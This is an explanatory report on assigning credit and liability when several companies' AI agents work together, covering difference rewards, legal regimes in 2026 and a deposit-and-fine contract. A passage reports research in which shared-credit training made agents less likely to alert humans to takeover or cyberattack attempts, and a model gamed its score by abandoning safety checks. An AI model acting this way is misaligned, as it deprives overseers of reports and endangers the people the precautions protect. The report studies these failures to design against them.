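An agent cannot easily learn from a score that mostly reflects what others did. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) points out that one agent's mistake can cancel out another's useful action. In 2017, Peter Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind described a related failure called the lazy agent problem. Once one agent has learned to do the job fairly well, a second agent's early attempts to help tend to get in the way and lower the team's score, so the second agent learns to do nothing. The result looks the same as free-riding by an operator, although the agent is not saving effort at the others' expense.

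David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer had already developed a remedy, now usually called the difference reward. Each agent's score is the team's actual result minus the result the team would have had if that agent had taken some default action:

*Dᵢ* = *G* − *G*₋ᵢ.

Here *G* is the actual result and *G*₋ᵢ is the result with agent *i*'s action replaced and everything else unchanged.

Suppose that in one job of the pharmacy chain, the pharmacy's agent catches a wrong dose that would have done 200 of harm. The drone then takes a shortcut and spoils the medicine, which also does 200 of harm. The diagnostic and prescribing agents did nothing that a default action would have changed. (The wrong dose came from a doctor's old note.)

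| Agent | Team's actual result | Result with that agent's default action | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | −200 | −200 | 0 |
| Prescribing | −200 | −200 | 0 |
| Pharmacy | −200 | −400 | +200 |
| Drone | −200 | 0 | −200 |

Under a team score, all four agents receive −200, so training discourages the pharmacy's check as much as the drone's shortcut. The difference reward encourages the check and discourages the shortcut. It is an individual penalty, and it relies on the same kind of "what if" comparison as failure attribution.

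It has similar weaknesses. The developer has to rerun the job or predict how it would have gone, which is possible in a simulation but not with a real patient. The choice of default action also affects the answer. If two agents check the same prescription, removing either check changes nothing, so both receive zero and training does not reward either agent for continuing to check.

The Shapley value deals with this last case by averaging what each agent contributes when it joins, across every order in which the agents could join one at a time. The first of the two checkers to join saves 200 and the other saves nothing, so each receives an average of 100. The number of orders grows from 24 with four agents to more than 3.6 million with ten, so developers usually estimate the value.

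### Shared rewards for teams of language models

Lazy agents have also appeared in teams of language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces them to the formula that a common training method uses to convert scores into adjustments over several turns. Its remedy includes a Shapley-inspired measure of each agent's influence.

In a larger experiment, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small company, with one agent as chief executive and up to eight specialists. It gave every agent's actions the same credit, based on the group's result, instead of scoring agents individually. Over 200 training steps, the model's average score on 16 tests it had not trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, had trained only the coordinating agent, partly because they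 could not tell which agents deserved credit.

Shared credit also led the agents to review one another's work more often. They did so in 67% of jobs, up from 40%, although nobody rewarded reviews directly. This is the best evidence so far that a collective signal can lead AI agents to monitor their peers.

The same training made the agents less open with outsiders. Zarov and colleagues put them in three invented situations where somebody should have alerted a human. Almost all agents refused to do anything harmful themselves, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a falsified safety report refused. But as training went on, they became less likely to report an attempted takeover or a cyberattack to people. Reporting in the third situation, which involved whistleblowing, fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect reporting fell because training never rewarded outside reports, but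 they did not test this.

Group fines pose the same danger for companies. A developer that trains agents on a shared result should therefore score reports to humans separately, and never penalize the team more for honestly reporting a failure than for staying silent.

Scoring only the result can also lead agents to stop using checks. Malenfant let one model, Muse Spark 1.1, repeatedly revise its own instructions to raise its team's score. Success rose from 22% to 100%, while the use of checks fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the most attractive option in the practice cases was always the unsafe one, so it no longer needed to check. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

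A modified method avoided this by pairing cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options, replaying each with and without the check, and giving credit for the difference the check made. The agents then kept checking under all three patterns. A difference reward can therefore preserve a precaution that a team score would have trained agents to drop, as long as the practice cases require it.

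### When the agents are copies of one model

All nine of the agents that Zarov and colleagues trained used the same model and differed only in their roles, their instructions and what they had seen so far. Retraining such a model after one agent fails changes every copy, including those that did nothing wrong, so training can't penalise one agent without penalising the group. Investigators need to know what situation the agent was in when it failed, so that the developer can reproduce the failure and correct it, but they don't need to know which copy failed.

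Correcting a single behavior can prevent many group failures. In the collective-risk game, Qwen3-235B contributed steadily for nine rounds and then almost always contributed nothing in the last, so groups of six copies nearly always fell short of the target by one round's contributions. Huynh and colleagues calculated that, of the 323 failed groups that mixed Qwen with another model, 92% would have reached the target if Qwen had contributed its ordinary amount instead of zero in the last round.

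It also makes errors coincide. Six different models would probably not all have stopped in the same round. Johnson similarly points out that when agents vote on the quality of information, several copies of one model do not provide independent opinions. A faulty correction spreads just as widely. Developers should therefore test a retrained model on jobs that used to go well, and operators should not all switch to it on the same day.

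Mixing models can help or hurt a group's chances of reaching the target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached it, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups did. The Gemini agents contributed exactly their share, which left no margin for a partner's mistake. One Grok agent, which habitually contributed more than its share, enabled most groups with five Qwen agents to reach the target.

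If the copies belong to four different operators, a group fine charges four companies for a defect that none of them can remove. They can replace the model, but a group penalty can lead them to choose badly. All members suffer the same loss when the group fails, so whoever contributed least always ends up with more than its partners. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copied whichever model earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen tended to take over. At a 90% risk, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model was chosen at random. In larger populations, where agents met many different partners, Gemini won instead at moderate and high risk.

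The four operators could make the same mistake. Suppose the fine is 100 each and one operator skips care. It can expect to pay 7 per job in fines, while each careful partner pays 11 in fines and care, so the careless operator's model looks cheapest. But if all four are careful, each pays only 6. Operators that choose models by cost should therefore compare whole chains rather than operators within one chain.

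## Designing shared liability for models from several companies

An operator comparing whole chains also needs to know what it would owe if its chain failed. As of December 2026, no statute in the United States, the European Union or Singapore is written for harm that several companies' agents cause together, so the operator's liability depends on general law and contracts.

### The law in December 2026

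California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm on its own. The company can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that another company was at fault. In the pharmacy chain, the prescribing company could not blame its agent's autonomy but could still blame the pharmacy, and the law would not help the patient find out which agent failed.

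The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. Only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover business losses, so a company that lost 200 on a failed job couldn't use it to recover the money.

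The directive makes some facts easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. This helps a patient who knows which product failed more than one who has four equally suspect products. Each of the four has a one-in-four chance of being the defective one, which a court would probably not call likely. However, a company that sells the whole chain as a single product is liable for a defect in any part.

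US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not add reasonable safeguards. The bill would therefore be relevant to a case like the Hugging Face breach but not to a wrong prescription. Each company would be liable for its own recklessness or missing safeguards, which someone would still have to prove.

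Congress has not passed the bill. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) found no federal statute on agent liability as of November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain, with Democrats controlling Congress and a Republican in the White House. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing some new duties on AI developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), these duties cover risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so AB 316 would probably survive.

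Singapore has a discussion paper but no new law. IMDA's working group tested the existing rules on an invented case. Alice tells her assistant agent to book a popular class that opens for booking at midnight, and to ask her before doing anything drastic. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance and Alice is asleep, so the agent hacks into the service, causing further downtime and exposing other customers' documents. The group thought this could happen even if every company in the chain had taken reasonable care, in which case the victims might be unable to show that anyone was negligent.

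The group therefore also considered strict liability for a defined set of companies, such as the developer, the system provider and the deployer. A victim could claim against any of them, and they would divide the cost afterwards. To spare the victim a long wait, the law could name one company to pay first, chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the harm. Some members objected that strict liability would treat companies that had invested in testing the same as those that had not. The group discussed limiting liability to a fixed amount, or to companies within one or two steps of the harm, but recommended nothing.

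### When one company could owe the whole loss

Courts impose joint and several liability only after finding at least two companies liable for the same harm. The EU directive requires it in that situation. Common-law courts generally reach the same result when two careless operators contribute to a single, indivisible injury. In California, joint and several liability normally covers only financial losses, and each defendant owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Suppose two operators are equally at fault for an injury that results in 120 in medical bills and 80 in damages for pain, and one operator is insolvent. The other would owe all of the 120 and half of the 80, or 160 in total.

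If all four operators were careless and one of them caused the harm, a court could follow the rule from the hunting case. If only one was careless and nobody can tell which, the client would usually lose, unless a court extended the more generous rule for surgical teams. General law therefore usually leaves the client uncompensated for an untraceable fault when most members of the group are innocent.

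Contracts also affect who bears the loss. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. An operator held liable for a faulty model might therefore recover nothing from the developer.

### Making other developers pay the excess

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a liability pool for catastrophes. If one frontier developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the others cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them is.

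Suppose a developer causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $200 billion. A competitor that accounts for 20% of the other developers' combined risk would owe $60 billion of the remaining $300 billion. If it had halved its risk beforehand, it would owe about $33 billion.

The reward for safety depends on how the pool measures risk. Friedman suggests a formula based on inputs such as computing power, number of parameters and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size. A developer that doubled its safety testing but trained the same model would owe as much as before, so the formula would also need to include evidence of precautions.

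Friedman's main answer to moral hazard is to have the pool pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its assets. That developer then has as much to lose as it does today, so the pool makes it neither more careless nor more careful. Any improvement must come from the other developers, and Friedman argues that if they fear a reckless competitor, they will watch it more closely.

They can do this only if they can see and influence what the competitor does. Friedman expects developers to agree on shared safety practices and audits, and would add an antitrust exemption if necessary. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley has rejected such an exemption outright. Friedman based the pool on the state insurance guaranty associations, which seem to have made some insurers less careful. Basing the pool's charges on real risk might work better.

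Friedman would also consider letting the pool pay before the responsible developer fails, for instance if that developer were close to a safety breakthrough. The developer could then repay the others over time. This exception weakens his answer to moral hazard, because every developer would have a reason to present itself as too valuable to lose.

The proposal does not cover untraceable faults, because it requires one developer to be found liable first. Designers could extend it by treating the entire loss as the excess whenever several companies' models were involved and nobody could identify which model was at fault. But this would remove the proposal's protection against moral hazard, which is that a developer must use up its own money first.

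### Strict liability for developers alone

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months.

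One wrong prescription falls far below these limits. But if the same model made small dosing errors for thousands of patients, the deaths over a year might add up to a catastrophe. Claimants would still have to show that the model had caused the deaths.

All frontier developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect without knowing which developer was most to blame. The developers would then divide the bill according to how much each had contributed to the harm, which would still require tracing the fault. If all four operators use the same developer's model, there are no shares to settle, since that developer bears the whole cost.

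Panellists at the event Keith reported on thought liability would be harder to establish when several parties had modified an open model. The bill would keep a developer that publishes its model's weights liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions.

The bill exempts deployers, end users and suppliers of tools, and cancels contracts that make others reimburse the developer. This protects a small pharmacy that could never test the underlying model. But the new liability gives the pharmacy no extra reason to check prescriptions, even though the pharmacy may be the only company able to catch a bad one. The bill keeps existing negligence claims, so operators could still be liable for their own carelessness, but a victim would have to prove it.

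### A legal entity for AI agents

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. It would connect each agent's actions to human owners and give agents that can copy themselves or vanish a lasting identity with money to lose.

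If the agents of all four operators worked through one A-corp, the client could sue it without knowing which agent had failed. The loss would come out of money the agents shared, so this would in effect be a group penalty. The owners would then have to decide who should bear the loss, and free-riding could return inside the company. If each operator had its own A-corp, the client would face four legal entities instead of four operators, and the fault would be no easier to trace.

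Another limit is that an A-corp cannot pay for more harm than its money covers, so the law would need to require a minimum amount of capital or insurance. It would also have to stop owners from closing an A-corp after a failure and opening another. It is uncertain whether agents would protect the company's money, since some of the models in the earlier experiments responded closely to their own payoffs and others hardly responded at all.

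### Deposits and a shared ledger

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a marketplace for agents with different owners, run on a public blockchain. Agents propose and vote on the rules for each task, ordinary software carries out the work under those rules, and people settle problems. Each agent must have a human owner who is responsible for it. Agents deposit a stake, but only humans can set the minimum amount. If the system detects suspicious work, it can stop it automatically.

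The ledger records which services exchanged work and under what terms, so it could help settle many disputes about handoffs. It doesn't show what happened inside a service. An investigator could see that the prescribing agent received a dose from the diagnostic agent, but not why it misread the dose. Ruan and Zhang also assume that most owners are reasonable and will correct their agents when they have to pay.

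Whether the stakes deter carelessness depends on a simple inequality:

chance of losing the stake × stake > gain from carelessness.

By the earlier calculation for the four operators, the stake would have to be above 160 if tracing is right half the time. If the stake is 100, tracing would have to be right more than 80% of the time.

If neither is possible, the other members have to pay something too. The contract below does this for four operators that can each deposit 100 and can use tracing that is right half the time.

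### Who joins and what they deposit

The contract should list its members before work begins. Each member is an operator, and companies with the same owner count as one member. Members also register their agents and the models those agents run on. A coordinating agent can choose partners only from this list, and any operator can refuse to work with a particular partner.

The contract binds only those who sign it, so a patient or another outsider can still sue, and a court may divide the loss differently. The members should therefore agree to subtract whatever they have paid under the contract from what they owe one another after a judgment.

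Each operator deposits 100 with an independent company and must top up the deposit after any loss before starting another job. A single deposit is not enough for an operator with many jobs open at once. Even if everyone is careful and failures are independent, an operator with 20 open jobs has about a 6% chance of at least two failures. The chance of three or more is below 1%, so a deposit of 200 would normally be enough. If all the jobs use the same model, several may fail together, and the operator should deposit more.

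### How the members trace a failure

Members keep the records recommended earlier for tracing and send copies to a neutral party. If an operator cannot produce a record it promised to keep, the contract treats that operator as the one at fault, because otherwise destroying evidence could cost less than losing a case.

The client and the members agree in advance on a test for whether a job has failed. If a job fails, an investigator with no stake in the result has a fixed time to name one operator and the duty it neglected. If the evidence doesn't favour any suspect, the investigator should name nobody, and each operator pays 80.

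The members also need to measure the investigator's accuracy, which they can do by planting faults in practice jobs and counting how often the investigator names the right operator. With 100 planted faults, a score of 50% could reflect a true accuracy from about 40% to 60%. They should also check whether the investigator names some operators too often, since it might blame the operator whose agent acts last for everyone's mistakes.

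### What each operator pays

After a failure, the named operator pays 100 and each of the other three pays 60. If a careless operator caused the failure, the investigator has an even chance of naming it, so its expected payment is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. This is just enough to make care worth its cost of 4 per job.

When everyone is careful, 2% of jobs still fail, and the investigator is equally likely to name any of the four. Each one's expected loss is then 0.02 × (¼ × 100 + ¾ × 60) = 1.4 per job, compared with 1.6 under a flat fine of 80. The table shows the lowest fines that work at other levels of accuracy.

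| Tracing accuracy | Named operator pays | Each of the others pays | Total collected | Average loss per careful operator, per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 73.3 | 320 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 280 | 1.40 |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 250 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 100 | 33.3 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |

At 50% accuracy, the members save only 40 per failure compared with a flat fine of 80 each. If an investigation costs more than 40, they would be better off paying the flat fine, unless they also need to learn what went wrong. At 70% accuracy, they save 120.

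These fines are large enough only if tracing is as accurate as assumed. If it were right only 40% of the time, a careless operator would expect to pay 76, so skipping care would save money. The members could start by charging the others 67 instead of 60, which would cost a careful operator 1.5 per job. They could lower the charge once more tests had confirmed the investigator's accuracy.

The mixed fine gives operators slightly less reason to check their partners. One careless partner costs a careful operator about 3.3 per job in extra fines, compared with 4 under a flat fine. The mixed fine also gives operators less reason to sabotage each other. A saboteur that doesn't plant evidence can expect to pay 80 while costing the others 200, so the griefing factor falls from 3 to 2.5.

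The limit of 100 also makes it hard to reward members for reporting failures that the client might miss. Suppose the first operator to report pays 40 less, and each of the four is equally likely to be first. To keep the average at 80, the contract would have to charge the operators the investigator does not name 80 instead of 60. A careful operator would then lose 1.5 per job. If the others were keeping quiet, it would gain by reporting whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 53%. For failures that are easy to hide, the larger discount described earlier is better, even though it leaves no room to charge the named operator more.

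### Appeals

A named operator can appeal against being named. The other three cannot appeal on the ground that they did nothing wrong, because they agreed to pay 60 after any failure. Any member can dispute whether the job failed.

A successful appeal saves the operator 40, the difference between the two fines. A fee that is refunded only if the appeal succeeds can discourage operators that know they were careless from appealing. Suppose a panel clears 70% of the operators that the investigator wrongly named and 20% of those that it correctly named. With a fee of 20, a wrongly named operator gains an average of 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 20 = 22 by appealing, while a careless one loses an average of 8.

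If the operator wins, it gets its 40 back. The four fines still add up to 240, so the client does not have to return anything. The panel should give any other operator a chance to reply before naming it as the culprit.

### Where the money goes

After a failure, the client receives 200 of the 280 collected. The remaining 80 should not go back to the members, because refunding 20 to each would cut the average penalty for a careless operator from 80 to 60.

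The surplus could go to a fund that compensates clients of other chains when their operators can't pay. The people who run the fund should have no part in deciding whether a job failed or who was at fault. The surplus is smaller than the 120 under a flat fine, so an outsider who received it would also have less to gain from bribing an operator.

More accurate tracing can lower the total fines. At 70% accuracy, the fines exactly cover the harm. At 80%, the only payment is the named operator's 100, which covers half of the client's loss, so the members would need insurance for the rest.

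The surplus could also create a legal problem, because courts in many common-law countries will not enforce a penalty for breach of contract that is out of proportion to the loss. Describing the 60 as a payment due after any failed job, like an insurance contribution, might reduce this risk. The members should get legal advice before relying on this wording.

### Leaving the group and reviewing the rules

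An operator can leave after finishing its current jobs. Its deposit stays in place for a further period because some failures appear late. At 6% interest, leaving a deposit of 100 in place for six months costs the operator about 3, which is less than it spends on care for a single job. An operator that leaves with unpaid fines cannot return under any name until it has paid them.

Members should review the contract at fixed intervals, such as every 500 jobs. If everyone is careful, about 10 of those jobs should fail. One operator that is always careless would raise the average to 35. Careful operators would have 18 or more failures by chance only about 1% of the time, so a result that high should lead to an investigation.

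A review can also change the fines, but only for future jobs. Otherwise, members could wait for a costly failure and then vote to reduce their fines for it.

### Signs that the scheme is failing

A fall in reported incidents may mean that operators have become more careful or have started hiding failures. Members can tell the difference by comparing the reports with clients' complaints and with planted faults. If operators reported 40 of 50 planted faults in one period and only 25 of 50 in the next, they are probably concealing real failures too.

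Careful members may also start to leave. An operator loses 1.4 per job in fines when its three partners are careful, but about 4.7 when one of them is careless. The review should compare how many planted faults the departing operators caught with how many the remaining ones catch. If the best operators are leaving, raising everyone's fine could drive out more of them, so the group should first look for the careless member.

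Disputes over tracing are another warning sign, although some appeals are normal when the investigator is wrong half the time. If the panel keeps clearing the same operator, or members spend more than 40 per failure arguing about the culprit, tracing costs more than it saves. The contract should then return to a flat fine of 80 until tracing improves.

Finally, an operator may come back under a new name after a penalty. Members should look for applicants that arrive soon after an expulsion and share an owner, a bank account or an unusual agent setup with the expelled company. Using the same popular model is weak evidence on its own, because a new company may have good reasons to choose it. If the group cannot establish who owns an applicant, it should ask for a larger deposit or refuse the application.
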